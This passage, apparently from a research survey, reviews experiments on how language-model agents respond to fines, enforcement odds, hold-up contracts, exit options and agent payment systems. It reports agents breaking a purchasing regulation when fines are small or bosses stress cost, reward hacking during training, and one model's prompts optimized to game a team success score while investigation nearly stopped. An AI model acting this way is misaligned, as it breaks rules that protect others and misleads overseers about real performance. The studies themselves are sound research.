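Neither suite varies the delay between a breach and its penalty. In CT-Bench, code contracts take effect the moment a player enters a square, and ordinary promises carry no penalty. In ContractSim, the only penalty is that the partner may stop performing. The partner sees every missed payment or delivery immediately, so it can stop the following week. The results therefore don't show how agents would respond to a fine imposed months later, or to a breach that takes time to discover.

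In the example contract, a caterer that never delivers collects \$62 before a conditional customer stops paying. If the customer learned of the missing delivery one payment later, the caterer would collect \$130.

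## Tests of uncertain, partial and paid-for enforcement

Neither CT-Bench nor ContractSim tests an agent that has some chance of escaping the penalty for a breach. According to Becker's theory of deterrence, such an agent should comply if the expected penalty exceeds its gain from breaching, however the rule is worded.

### A rule that costs \$2,400 to follow

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, August 2026) tested this prediction on twelve models. Each model acted as a company's purchasing assistant, with a prompt that asked for good value because budgets were tight. An employee wanted printer toner and listed five vendors. The cheapest charged \$2,800 and delivered in two days. A state environmental regulation required vendors to hold a certificate for purchases above \$1,000. The cheapest certified vendor charged \$5,200 and took a week, so complying cost at least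 \$2,400 more.

The assistant had promised nothing, so the experiment tests whether it obeys a law rather than whether it keeps an agreement. But the calculation is the same as for a contract with a penalty.

Okamoto and colleagues worded the rule in three ways. One version said the state required certified vendors, another neutrally mentioned that a regulation existed, and the third said following it was not mandatory. They also varied what the prompt said about enforcement.

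| Enforcement | Stated chance of getting caught | Fine | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | | | |
| Small | "unlikely but possible" | \$2,400 | \$480 |
| Medium | "possible" | \$4,800 | \$2,400 |
| Large | "likely" | \$7,200 | \$5,760 |

The expected fines are based on 20, 50 and 80 percent chances of being fined, which the assistants never saw. With those chances, an assistant that minimized expected cost would break the rule when the fine was small and follow it when the fine was large. The next table gives compliance for six of the models and the average for all twelve, with 25 attempts per model in each column.

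| Model | Required, no fine | Neutral, no fine | Required, small fine | Optional, large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 71% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 60% | 100% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 40% | 34% | 18% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 19% | 62% | 27% |
| All twelve | 98% | 70% | 84% | 73% |

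#### Small fines and lower compliance

Mentioning a small fine reduced average compliance with a firm requirement from 98 to 84 percent. Most of the drop came from Gemini, Gemma and GLM, while five models stayed at 100 percent. With the neutral wording, the small fine reduced compliance in half of the models, including Kimi, whose compliance fell from 93 to 40 percent.

Okamoto and colleagues compare this to an experiment at daycare centers by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), in which more parents collected their children late after the centers introduced a fine. On this view, a fine turns a prohibition into a price. A simpler explanation is that when a prompt mentions no penalty, an assistant might assume that breaking the law has serious consequences. If it then learns that the fine is only \$2,400 and unlikely, deterrence theory also predicts that it will comply less. An experimenter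 could distinguish the two explanations by telling some assistants that there is no penalty.

Stronger enforcement usually restored compliance. With the neutral wording, Gemini complied 10 percent of the time at the small fine, 66 percent at the medium and 86 percent at the large. Deterrence theory predicts this increase, but the likelihood of a fine rose along with its size, so it is unclear which mattered. Comparing a "likely" fine of \$3,000 with an "unlikely" fine of \$12,000 would help to answer this, because both average \$2,400.

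#### The wording of the rule

Expected costs don't fully explain Gemini's choices. When the fine was large, Gemini complied 86 percent of the time under the neutral wording but only 18 percent when the prompt called the rule optional. The expected costs were the same under both wordings, \$8,560 for the cheapest vendor and \$5,200 for the cheapest certified one, so an assistant that only compared costs would have chosen the certified vendor every time.

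Changing one verb in a regulation could affect compliance as much as adding a fine. With no fine mentioned, Grok always complied when the wording was "expects" certified vendors, but only 8 percent of the time when it was "recommends". With the large fine, it always complied under both wordings. So a penalty can increase compliance a great deal when a rule is weakly worded, but little or not at all when the wording is already firm.

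Okamoto and colleagues also suggest that commercial words for the penalty weaken its effect more than legal ones do, but the pattern is not clear. At the medium level, Gemini complied 64 percent of the time when the penalty was called a "fine", 60 percent when it was a "surcharge", 48 percent when it was a "penalty" and 28 percent when it was a "charge".

#### Colleagues, managers and deadlines

News of a fine elsewhere had a strong effect. With the neutral wording and the small fine, Grok's compliance rose from 8 to 92 percent when the employee mentioned that another office had just paid a \$4,800 fine for a similar order, and Gemini's rose from 12 to 80 percent. This fits deterrence theory, since the news makes a fine seem more likely and larger. News that the other office had escaped an audit caused a statistically reliable drop in compliance in only two models.

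Social pressure raised compliance without any stated penalty. In this comparison, compliance averaged 69 percent when the prompt neutrally mentioned a regulation with no fine, and 94 percent when it instead described complaints from local community groups.

Instructions from superiors often overrode the rule. When the prompt included a board policy that put cost first, five models almost never complied, whatever the fine. Yet the policy told them to put savings first only if the expected fine was less than the extra cost of a certified vendor, which was not the case when the fine was large. These models seem to have responded to the emphasis on cost without working out which choice was cheaper.

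Under the neutral wording and the small fine, a request for fast delivery cut compliance to 9 percent or less in every model. But the message also said that seven or eight days was too long, which ruled out both certified vendors. The drop therefore provides little evidence about how assistants weigh a penalty.

The assistants rarely hid their violations. In 96 percent of 6,743 violations, their explanation to the employee mentioned the rule or its enforcement. A company could therefore catch most violations cheaply by checking these explanations, which would raise the enforcement probability, q.

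### Frequent small fines and rare large ones

An experimenter can test whether the chance or the size of a penalty matters more by raising one and lowering the other so that the expected penalty stays the same. There is little evidence of this kind for language models. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison, run in October 2026 on small models during training rather than on agents deciding whether to keep an agreement.

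In this kind of training, a reward model scores each answer, and the trained model learns to produce answers that score well, even though some of those answers aren't good. Wang and colleagues checked a share of the answers against a more reliable score. Each checked answer received the reliable score instead, minus a penalty if the reward model's score had been much too high.

AI judges preferred the model's answers about 4 percentage points more often when 20 percent of answers were checked instead of 2 percent, with the expected fine held constant. Rare checks with severe fines were barely better than no checks.

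This doesn't show that the models responded more to the certainty of a fine than to its size, because a checked answer also lost its inflated score. Frequent checks therefore removed more of the gains from cheating, even though the expected fine stayed the same. The theory of crime has the same complication when offenders must return what they took. Rare fines also give a model few examples to learn from, whereas an agent that reads a contract knows about the penalty before incurring it.

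### Contracts that leave effort out

A higher penalty, or a better chance of collecting it, doesn't change conduct that the contract doesn't cover. Suppose two firms build software together, and an outsider can check whether each takes part but not how hard it works. Hard work costs a firm 3 and adds 2 to each firm's revenue. Each firm does better by slacking, whatever the other does, though each would gain 1 if both worked hard. A contract can make both firms take part, but neither is predicted to work hard, so the result is only second best.

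*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, May 2026) proves that self-interested agents must lose some welfare in situations of this kind. The proof assumes that every available contract leaves some circumstances in which no best outcome is an equilibrium. The loss follows almost immediately from that assumption. The assumption fails if, for example, a contract can attach large enough payments to the right outcome, so the theorem's practical importance depends on how much an outsider can verify.

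Huang and colleagues measured the size of the loss in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate if the other will. They added a hidden choice between high and low effort to each action. Five models played with no contract, with a contract they knew would not be enforced, or with one that a program enforced. The enforced contract could depend on whether a player cooperated, but not on the player's effort.

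The table shows average scores, where 100 means that agents always reached the outcome with the highest total payoff.

| Game and instruction | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, maximize own payoff | 0 | 10 | 39 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, neither instruction | 9 | 89 | 87 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, maximize group payoff | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stag hunt, maximize own payoff | 15 | 17 | 32 |
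| Stag hunt, neither instruction | 28 | 94 | 82 |
| Stag hunt, maximize group payoff | 100 | 100 | 98 |

With an enforced contract, agents that maximized their own payoff cooperated 82 percent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and 98 percent in the stag hunt, but often with low effort. They fell about 60 points short of the best score in the first game and 68 in the second. When agents couldn't choose their effort level, the shortfall was only 16 points in each game, so most of the loss came from low effort, which the contract couldn't prevent.

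The loss in earnings was smaller than these scores suggest. The selfish agents under enforced contracts earned 63 percent as much in the prisoner's dilemma, and 87 percent as much in the stag hunt, as agents that served the group earned without contracts.

These results show why a neutral prompt is useful. Agents with neither instruction did about as well in the prisoner's dilemma with an unenforced contract as with an enforced one, but they rarely reached the best outcome without a contract. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from making an agreement rather than from enforcing it.

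Huang and colleagues estimated how much weight each model gave to the group's total payoff when it had no contract and no instruction about whom to serve. The estimate was close to zero for four of the five models, with GPT-4o the exception. These four may be unwilling to make sacrifices unprompted but willing to do what they have agreed to, unless told to put themselves first.

Agents can agree to poor terms even when those terms are enforceable. In a fishing game, a program held each agent to the catch limit in its group's contract, but selfish agents still tried to exceed it in 28 percent of rounds. Groups often set limits far below what the lake could sustain. When fish stocks grew predictably, groups with enforced contracts caught less in total than groups without contracts.

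### Effort that mostly helps a teammate

When nobody can check how hard team members work, the team can give each of them a share of the result. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, July 2026) tests how large that share must be before an agent makes an effort that mostly helps someone else. The study builds on Bengt Holmström's theory of teams, in which members share the team's output but each bears the full cost of its own effort.

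Each agent has to choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only its teammate can find out which one, by paying a cost, k, and giving up a simple task worth 0.35. The teammate can then post an anonymous warning. In a controlled version, a program plays the partner so that the team succeeds exactly when the tested agent investigates. Success is worth 1 to the team, and the agent receives a share, α. If it cares only about its own payoff, it should investigate when

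α ≥ 0.35 + k.

The team gains from an investigation whenever 0.35 + k is below 1. At k = 0.1, an agent with a share of 0.4 gains 0.05 by doing the simple task instead, but the team loses 0.55.

Three models switched close to the predicted point. The table shows how often they investigated when doing so would leave them 0.05 worse off, make no difference, or leave them 0.05 better off.

| Model | Loses 0.05 | No difference | Gains 0.05 |
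|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | 100% |

Across nine values of k, the share at which each model began to investigate most of the time was within 0.03 of the prediction on average. So some current models can respond precisely to incentives when a prompt states the payoffs.

The match is less impressive for Claude Opus 4.8 because it investigated in 46 percent of all the decisions in which investigating would lose it money. It must therefore have investigated more often when the loss was large than when it was 0.05, which is hard to explain by a simple comparison of payoffs. Claude Fable 5 investigated in 98 percent of such decisions. Both models answered every question about the payoffs correctly, and in some of their explanations they said they wanted to protect the teammate from an unsafe choice. They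 might investigate less in a story that didn't involve safety.

In the full game, both agents have to investigate, post warnings and act on them. Investigating benefits the pair when k is below 0.3, but when k is above 0.15, either agent could gain by leaving the work to the other. GPT-5.6 Sol investigated 99 percent of the time at k = 0.15 and 70 percent at k = 0.3, well above the 0.15 limit for a selfish agent. One reason may be that the full game scores the two agents jointly. Fable 5 investigated only 6 percent of the time at k = 0.15, the reverse of its behavior in the controlled version.

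Most models never got the full benefit of teamwork. At k = 0.1, where even a selfish agent does better by investigating if its partner also investigates, GPT-5.6 Sol's teams always succeeded and those of Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 78 percent of the time. Of the fourteen models with publicly available weights, eleven succeeded in about 1 percent of games or fewer. Some of these couldn't follow the required format, so their failures are weak evidence about willingness to cooperate.

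A good result can also hide a lack of effort. Malenfant used an automated method to rewrite the prompts of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to raise its scores. Its team success rate rose from 22 to 100 percent, while its investigation rate fell from 51 percent to almost zero. The new prompts exploited the fact that the most attractive option in the game was always the unsafe one. When Malenfant removed that pattern, the success rate fell to 12.5 percent. A client who pays only for results could encourage similar shortcuts.

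### Choosing a group that can punish

In the experiments above, the agents didn't pay for enforcement. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), agents could spend their own tokens on sanctions. Seven agents running the same model played fifteen rounds. In each round, they chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute to their group's fund. The fund grew by 60 percent and paid out equally to the group's members.

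Members of the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 more tokens rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. If nobody spent anything on sanctions, each agent would get 52 tokens per round when everyone contributed fully and 40 when nobody contributed. The prompts didn't tell agents what to aim for.

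| Model | Tokens contributed | Chose the group with sanctions | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 43.5 |
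| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 39.8 |

The first four are conventional models, and the others are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Every conventional model contributed more than every reasoning model. One o1-mini agent started in the group with sanctions, but after being punished, it left to free-ride in the other group.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning may impair cooperation, but in their tests o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning setting rose. Its payoff fell, and at the highest setting agents earned less than if nobody had contributed, probably because each token spent on punishment took three more from the punished agent. That setting and o1-preview each had only one run. The conventional and reasoning models also differ in many ways besides reasoning, so comparing them can't isolate its effect.

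People in the original experiment with this design punished more than they rewarded, by a ratio of 1.66 to 1. All the models rewarded more than they punished, and GPT-4o never punished. These rewards only move tokens between members, so they help the group only if they encourage contributions.

The researchers also varied the price and strength of punishment for two models, running each variation once. Tripling the price hardly affected Llama, which rarely punished anyway. For o1-mini, it reduced how often the model chose the group with sanctions from 28 to 20 percent of cases, while weakening the punishment from three tokens to one raised that figure to 35 percent. With so few runs, these differences could easily be due to chance.

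These results date from January to March 2025, and the models are now old. Evidence from newer models is indirect. In Huang and colleagues' games without contracts, GPT-4o again put more weight on the group than four newer models did, and *CoopEval* found a similar gap between GPT-4o and its successors. Neither experiment let agents pay to punish each other, so they don't show whether newer models would join a group with sanctions.

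### The price of punishing

Two studies from 2025, by overlapping teams, tested how the price of punishing affects willingness to punish when the punisher has no stake in the outcome. One player divides 30 points with another. An observer with 10 points can accept the split or pay to wipe out the first player's earnings. People punish less as the price rises and as the split gets fairer.

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,017 people with 4,068 agents running GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The agents punished more often than people and punished a 16 to 14 split almost as readily as a 20 to 10 split. They also responded less to the price of punishing, which varied from 0 to 9 points. In a statistical model that predicted each decision, price accounted for 31 percent of the weight for people and between 11 and 28 percent for the four AI models.

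The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to the price than the other two. GPT-3.5 punished more as the price rose, which suggests that it didn't understand the choice. Liu and colleagues asked agents to rate their emotions before deciding, and a second experiment showed that this question made agents punish more and respond less to the price.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, found more variation among five models. DeepSeek-V3 punished unfair splits at nearly any price, as in the other study. The price had only a weak effect on whether Llama-3 punished, and Qwen-2.5 rarely punished at all. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o behaved most like people. The GPT-3.5 result conflicts with Liu and colleagues' finding for that model.

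An enforcer that ignores the price can be a useful deterrent. If the bakery knows the mill's agent will spend \$1,500 to recover \$1,000, the bakery has good reason to pay on time. But the mill bears the cost whenever the threat fails, and an agent that punishes a split of 16 to 14 might sue over trivial shortfalls. These models are older than the current ones, which may weigh costs better.

### Which terms researchers have varied

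No experiment described here varies q alone for agents that have made an agreement. Okamoto and colleagues raised q and the penalty, F, together. Compliance generally rose once F was large, though wording and instructions often mattered as much. Wang and colleagues traded q off against F, but only in training. In ContractSim, Sajja and Zimmermann warned agents that a breach might lose them future contracts, but didn't give a probability or an amount. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the severity of punishment separately, but did too few runs to show an effect.

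None of these experiments charges agents a fee, c, to make a commitment. Instead, they vary the cost of investigating, to which three recent models responded almost exactly as theory predicts, and the cost of punishing, to which most older models responded less than people did. An agent incurs those costs when it acts, but it must pay a commitment fee before it knows whether the other side will perform.

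## Tests of renegotiation, outside options and exit

A party that invests in a relationship also spends money before it knows what the other side will do. Suppose a supplier can adapt a water filter to fit one aquarium's tanks. The standard filter is worth \$10,000 to the aquarium and the adapted one \$22,000, and nobody else would buy either. Adapting it costs \$8,000, so the net gain would be \$4,000. But once the supplier has spent the money, the aquarium can offer only \$1,000. The supplier would lose \$7,000 by accepting and \$8,000 by refusing, so it accepts. A supplier that foresees this hold-up won't adapt the filter.

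### Four contracts for the same investment

*Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011) reports an experiment on this problem with 960 participants. The sellers faced the same numbers as the supplier, but in euros instead of thousands of dollars. The buyer could see whether the seller had adapted the unit, but a court could not verify it, so no contract could make the price depend on it. In October 2026, Yao, Yang and colleagues tested two language models under the same contracts in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*. The table shows the share of all pairs in which the seller adapted the unit. Pairs in which either side declined to take part count as not adapting.

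| Contract | After the seller decides whether to adapt | Should a selfish seller adapt? | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The buyer names a price, and the seller accepts or refuses | No | 42% | 0% |
| Fixed price | The buyer must pay 15 | No | 23% | 0% |
| Binding option | The buyer may pay 15, and otherwise there is no sale | Yes | 91% | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | The buyer may pay 15 or name another price, which the seller accepts or refuses | No | 67% | 0% |

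With a fixed price, the seller gets 15 whether or not it adapts the unit, so it has no reason to adapt it. The buyer would then pay 15 for a unit worth 10, so it should refuse to sign. A binding option works because the buyer will pay 15 only for a unit worth more than 15, so the seller has to adapt the unit to make a sale. Each side then ends up with 7. If the buyer can renegotiate, it can decline the option and offer almost nothing, which leaves the seller no better protected than without a contract.

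People invested more than this reasoning predicts. The renegotiable option raised the share of pairs with investment from 42 to 67 percent. A taste for fair outcomes doesn't easily explain the increase, because a fair-minded buyer could also offer 15 without a contract. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the contract acts as a reference point that shapes what each side feels entitled to.

A seller who has signed a contract with a stated price of 15 may find an offer of 1 insulting and refuse it. Refusing costs the seller only 1 but the buyer 21, so a buyer who fears a refusal has good reason to pay more. The seller doesn't need to be certain of a higher price to adapt the unit. If an unadapted unit sells for 1 and an adapted one sells for either 15 or 1, adapting is worthwhile when the chance of getting 15 is at least 57 percent.

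### The same contracts between language models

In the main experiment by Yao and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol acted as sales and procurement agents, each instructed to maximize its own side's profit. They played 1,440 one-shot games across 96 business stories, three pairings of seller and buyer, and five conditions. The extra condition had no contract, but the prompt mentioned 15 as a commonly quoted, non-binding price.

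Sellers adapted the unit in all 288 games with a binding option and in none of the others. In the 288 games with a renegotiable option, both sides always signed, the buyer always declined to pay 15, and the seller always accepted a new offer. Buyers named 864 prices across the experiment, and all but two were 0 or 1. Mentioning a price of 15 without a contract had no effect, so the number alone did not serve as a reference point.

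Yao and colleagues attribute the failure to what happens after the buyer declines the option. If declining ends the deal, the buyer loses an adapted unit worth 22, so it pays 15. If the buyer can still make an offer after declining, it gives up nothing. One Claude seller explained that "the buyer gains more by declining the option" whether or not the seller adapted the unit. On average, sellers expected adaptation to raise their revenue by 15 with a binding option and by less than 0.3 with a renegotiable one.

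The sellers were right to be pessimistic. No seller adapted a unit under a renegotiable option, so the games could not show how buyers would treat a seller who did. The researchers asked buyer agents separately what they would do with an adapted unit. None chose to exercise the option, and none offered more than 1 for a unit worth 22.

The two sides together gained 10 with a renegotiable option and 14 with a binding one. But the buyer kept 9 or 10 with the renegotiable option and only 7 with the binding one, so at a price of 15 it had no reason to give up the right to renegotiate. At a lower price of 11, a binding option would give the buyer 11 and the seller 3, and both would be better off than with renegotiation.

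#### Calculation or habit

Removing the instruction to maximize profit changed no investment decision. In Huang and colleagues' games, by contrast, agents with no instruction about whom to serve did well under unenforced agreements. One possible reason for the difference is that a buyer who declines an option breaks no promise. The prompts also still described the agents as sales and procurement agents, and half of the prompts described the payoffs as profit.

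The agents might have been repeating a textbook lesson that options protect investment. To check, Yao and colleagues changed the numbers in some games so that the lesson no longer held. In one game, adapting the unit cost 8 and raised its value from 14 to 42, and the option price was 10. The buyer would pay 10 even for the unadapted unit, so the seller would only lose money by adapting it. None of the 48 sellers in games of this kind adapted.

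In theory, hold-up should also disappear when the investor names the price. In another test, a buyer agent chose how much to invest before dealing with a pricing program. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the most profitable level in all 768 decisions, investing only when they could name the price. Smaller models did worse. When GPT-5.6 Luna could name the price, it gave up about \$89,000 of a possible \$137,000 on average, mostly by offering far more than the program would have accepted. The close match with theory may be limited to the strongest models.

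#### Ruling out renegotiation

Yao and colleagues recommend an option that excludes renegotiation for a firm whose agent has to invest first, provided the parties can commit to the exclusion. That commitment may be difficult because, after the buyer declines, the unit is still worth something to the buyer and nothing to the seller, so both would gain from a new deal. The experiment's rules prevented such a deal, but in a real contract neither party would want a court to enforce the exclusion.

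The games also left out much of what protects investment between firms. Each pair met once and exchanged no messages, so the buyer had made no promise and could not lose future business.

### Alternatives, promises and threats

A good outside option makes defection more tempting in a repeated game, but in a hold-up problem, an outside option for the buyer can protect the seller's investment. Suppose the supplier and the aquarium normally split the filter's value equally when they bargain. The price would be \$5,000 for the standard filter and \$11,000 for the adapted one, so the supplier won't adapt the filter, because doing so would cost \$8,000 and earn it only an extra \$6,000.

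Now suppose the aquarium could gain \$13,000 by dealing with someone else. It will leave unless it can buy the adapted filter from this supplier for \$9,000 or less, since otherwise it would gain less by staying. Adapting then earns the supplier \$1,000, and not adapting earns it nothing. Because the aquarium's alternative fixes the aquarium's gain at \$13,000, the supplier keeps any value it creates beyond that.

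People respond to such alternatives less sharply than the theory predicts. As Yao and colleagues summarize *Specific Investments, Holdup, and the Outside Option Principle* (Randolph Sloof, Joep Sonnemans and Hessel Oosterbeek, 2004), investment was still too low when the alternative was good enough to set the price. When it wasn't, hold-up was less of a problem than the theory predicts. Agents that calculate as carefully as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol might follow the theory more closely, but the buyers in their tests had no other supplier.

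Communication helps people too. In *Is There a Hold-up Problem?* (2004), Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson found that investment was low and coordination poor when people couldn't communicate, although pairs that did coordinate mostly reached fair outcomes. In *Promises, Threats and Fairness* (2004), they found that promises and threats both reduce hold-up, and that fairness makes promises more credible than threats. A buyer who promises an equal split can keep the promise while doing what seems fair, but a seller who threatens to refuse anything less than most of the gain would have to give up money to defend an unfair demand.

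It is hard to predict whether promises would work as well between AI agents. Agents often broke bare promises in the tests by Shi and colleagues, and a buyer here gains much more by breaking its promise than by keeping it. But a low offer would at least break the promise, whereas declining an option breaks no commitment.

### Contract choice by language models

A voluntary bonus creates a similar problem, because the worker makes the effort before the principal decides whether to pay. Fehr, Klein and Schmidt (2005), in *Fairness and Contract Design*, compared three ways for a principal to motivate a worker. An incentive contract has explicit, enforceable terms. Under a trust contract, the principal pays a generous wage in advance and hopes for effort in return. Under a bonus contract, the principal announces an extra payment for good work but is free to withhold it. When some participants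 cared about fairness, bonus contracts worked better than incentive contracts, while trust contracts worked worse.

In *The AI Agent's Dilemma*, Samuel Kirshner, Yiwen Pan and Jason Xianghua Wu (2025) gave language models the principal's role in a contracting game of this kind. The models chose enforceable incentive contracts where human principals often chose bonuses. Reasoning models relied on enforceable contracts even more, which is closer to what theory predicts for selfish players.

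Choosing an enforceable contract could lose the principal money when the worker is a person who would have worked hard for a bonus. But a bonus motivates only a worker who expects the principal to pay it. Buyers that offer at most \$1,000 for a filter worth \$22,000 would probably withhold a voluntary bonus as well. Such a principal is right to choose an enforceable contract, because workers would have little reason to trust its promise of a bonus.

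In Malenfant's controlled tests, Claude Fable 5, a newer model, usually helped a teammate at its own expense, so a bonus promised by a principal like Fable might be more credible. But the agents in those tests and in the hold-up games did not choose contracts, so it is uncertain whether newer models share the preference that Kirshner and colleagues found.

### Leaving as a threat and leaving as an escape

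The effect of exit on cooperation depends on who leaves and when. A supplier that has received only \$1,000 for an adapted filter can refuse to deal with the aquarium again, and that prospect gives the aquarium a reason to pay. But an aquarium that owes \$15,000 might leave before paying.

Suppose the aquarium needs a new filter every year. It gains \$7,000 a year if it pays the full \$15,000 for an adapted filter each time, or \$21,000 once if it pays only \$1,000 for one. If the supplier would then leave and nobody could replace it, the aquarium should pay in full as long as it expects at least three years of trade. If the supplier would instead stay and sell it standard filters for \$1,000, the aquarium would gain \$9,000 a year, more than it gains by paying in full, so the supplier's only effective threat is to leave.

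That threat is believable only if the supplier can earn more than \$1,000 a year elsewhere. It also fails if the aquarium can easily find another supplier who doesn't know what it did.

#### Agents that can walk away

Few experiments seem to give language model agents such a choice, but the hold-up games include a simple version. In these games, the buyer's ability to exit led sellers to adapt the unit only when exit was final. Sellers always adapted it under the binding option, where the buyer could walk away for free after seeing the unit, and never under the renegotiable option, where the buyer could decline and still bargain.

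Agents in those games could also refuse to sign, and refusing carried no penalty. Every buyer refused the fixed-price contract, which avoided a \$5,000 loss but also gave up the sale of a standard unit worth \$10,000. Each pair met only once, so no agent had a reputation from earlier games.

In the public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, agents could switch groups for free, and a free-rider could escape further punishment by leaving the sanctioning group, even if others remembered what it had done. Agents running o1-mini usually stayed out of that group, but three other models almost always chose it, so free exit doesn't make every agent leave.

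#### Choosing partners with a record

Agents can also choose partners by their records. In *Diagon*'s simulated labor market, any agent can post jobs or do them, and posters sometimes underpay. *Diagon* (2026) reports that agents formed repeated trading relationships far more often than expected by chance, and that posters with better payment histories tended to end up richer. This is consistent with workers avoiding bad payers, though agents that were already doing well may also have found it easier to pay in full. Workers can turn down a poster's next job without breaking an agreement, so the option to leave serves as a threat against underpayment rather than a way to escape a commitment.

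*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) also finds that records help. With a reputation system, cooperative agents gradually linked with each other and isolated defectors, and cooperation did not collapse. Agents without the system formed only sparse and loose links. This is good evidence that records help agents that can choose partners, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being able to leave.

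Records may be less useful to agents that must accept whatever partner they get. In *CoopEval*, agents saw a new partner's record but could not turn the partner down. Their only protection against a suspected defector was to defect, which damaged their own records. Tewolde and colleagues also found that in the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, every model except the Gemini ones free-rode or undercut 50 to 100 percent of the time. Many records were therefore bad from the start. In Krellner and Han's population model, where reputation worked much better, players could refuse a commitment without harming their standing.

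#### Whether agents value a lasting partner

The prospect of losing a partner can influence an agent only if it cares about keeping that partner. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared people with small open models in a repeated game where the experimenter either kept pairs together or shuffled them. People cooperated considerably more with a fixed partner. Most of the models cooperated at a high rate in both conditions or cooperated more when partners changed. The models therefore gave little sign of cooperating to protect a lasting relationship, though they may not represent the strongest models.

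*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that every model it tested in the prisoner's dilemma either cooperated far more than people or never cooperated. In human experiments, the option to punish raises contributions to public goods. But when punishment was available to the models, final-round contributions fell in four of the nine for which the researchers could make the comparison. The threat of punishment could therefore make some agents contribute less.

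In other tests, the relationship continues after a breach. *M3-BENCH* (2026) includes a task in which a borrower can default in any of eight successive loans, and another in which contesting an insurance claim triggers an audit with probability q. Such tasks can measure how an agent treats a partner that has cheated it. To study exit, an experimenter would also have to let the agent replace that partner.

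#### Leaving in the middle of an agreement

Agents may also differ over whether it is acceptable to leave an obligation by paying damages. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus analyzed 158,388 decisions in which five leading AI systems advised on efficient breach. On identical cases, the share of answers that recommended breach differed by as much as 96 percentage points between systems. Two firms could therefore sign the same contract with very different expectations about whether the other's agent would perform. However, advice to a client is only indirect evidence of what an agent would do with its own contract.

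None of these experiments appears to let an agent accept an obligation, receive part of the benefit, and then leave for a new partner. In Song and Han's population model, players who could exit accepted more commitments but then often abandoned the game. Language model agents might do the same, and they may find it easier to escape a bad record, since a firm could replace the agent with a new one.

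An experiment on this would need to vary the penalty for leaving and the value of the next partner separately, and to control whether debts and records follow the agent. It would also need to control who can leave, because exit works as a threat when only the party that has already performed can leave, and as an escape when only the party that still owes something can. Letting both leave at any time, as many real contracts do, would mix the two effects.

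## How commitments between agents are enforced in practice

Many payments between agents involve almost no commitment, because an agent pays for a piece of data or a computation in the same web exchange that delivers it. The most widely used system for this is x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase started. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) gives a total of about 130 million x402 transactions by May 2026. It is much harder to tell how much real business they represent. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that anyone who wants a high count can generate payments almost for free, and that nothing in the public record shows who controls them.

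Even such a brief exchange leaves one side at risk of a loss. In *SoK*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran x402's software on local test networks and made it fail at awkward moments. Under the default settings, the provider did the work but the payment then failed in both cases designed to produce that result. When the client paid first, no work went unpaid, but in two other cases the client paid and got nothing.

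More time passed between deal and delivery in Anthropic's field trial, *Project Deal* (2026). Agents running Claude models spent a week trading the belongings of 69 employees, and nobody approved the deals beforehand. The agents made 186 deals worth just over \$4,000 in total. The median price across this market and three practice versions was \$12. The employees then exchanged the goods in person. The trial is good evidence that agents can make deals people will carry out, but no agent had a chance to breach one, and an employee who backed out would have had to face a colleague.

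### An escrow payment, step by step

Escrow suits jobs that take longer. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard, proposed in February, for escrow between agents on the Ethereum blockchain. According to a security survey also titled *SoK* (2026), the proposal was a response to agents trading more than \$3 million (an unaudited figure) on one platform, Virtuals, with no escrow or checking of work.

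Suppose the bakery's agent hires another agent to write a report on wheat prices for \$100.

1. The bakery's agent creates a job that names the provider, an evaluator and an expiry time, and the two sides agree on the price.
2. The bakery's agent pays \$100 into a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. It can no longer withdraw the money on its own.
3. The provider delivers the report and records a reference to it on the blockchain.
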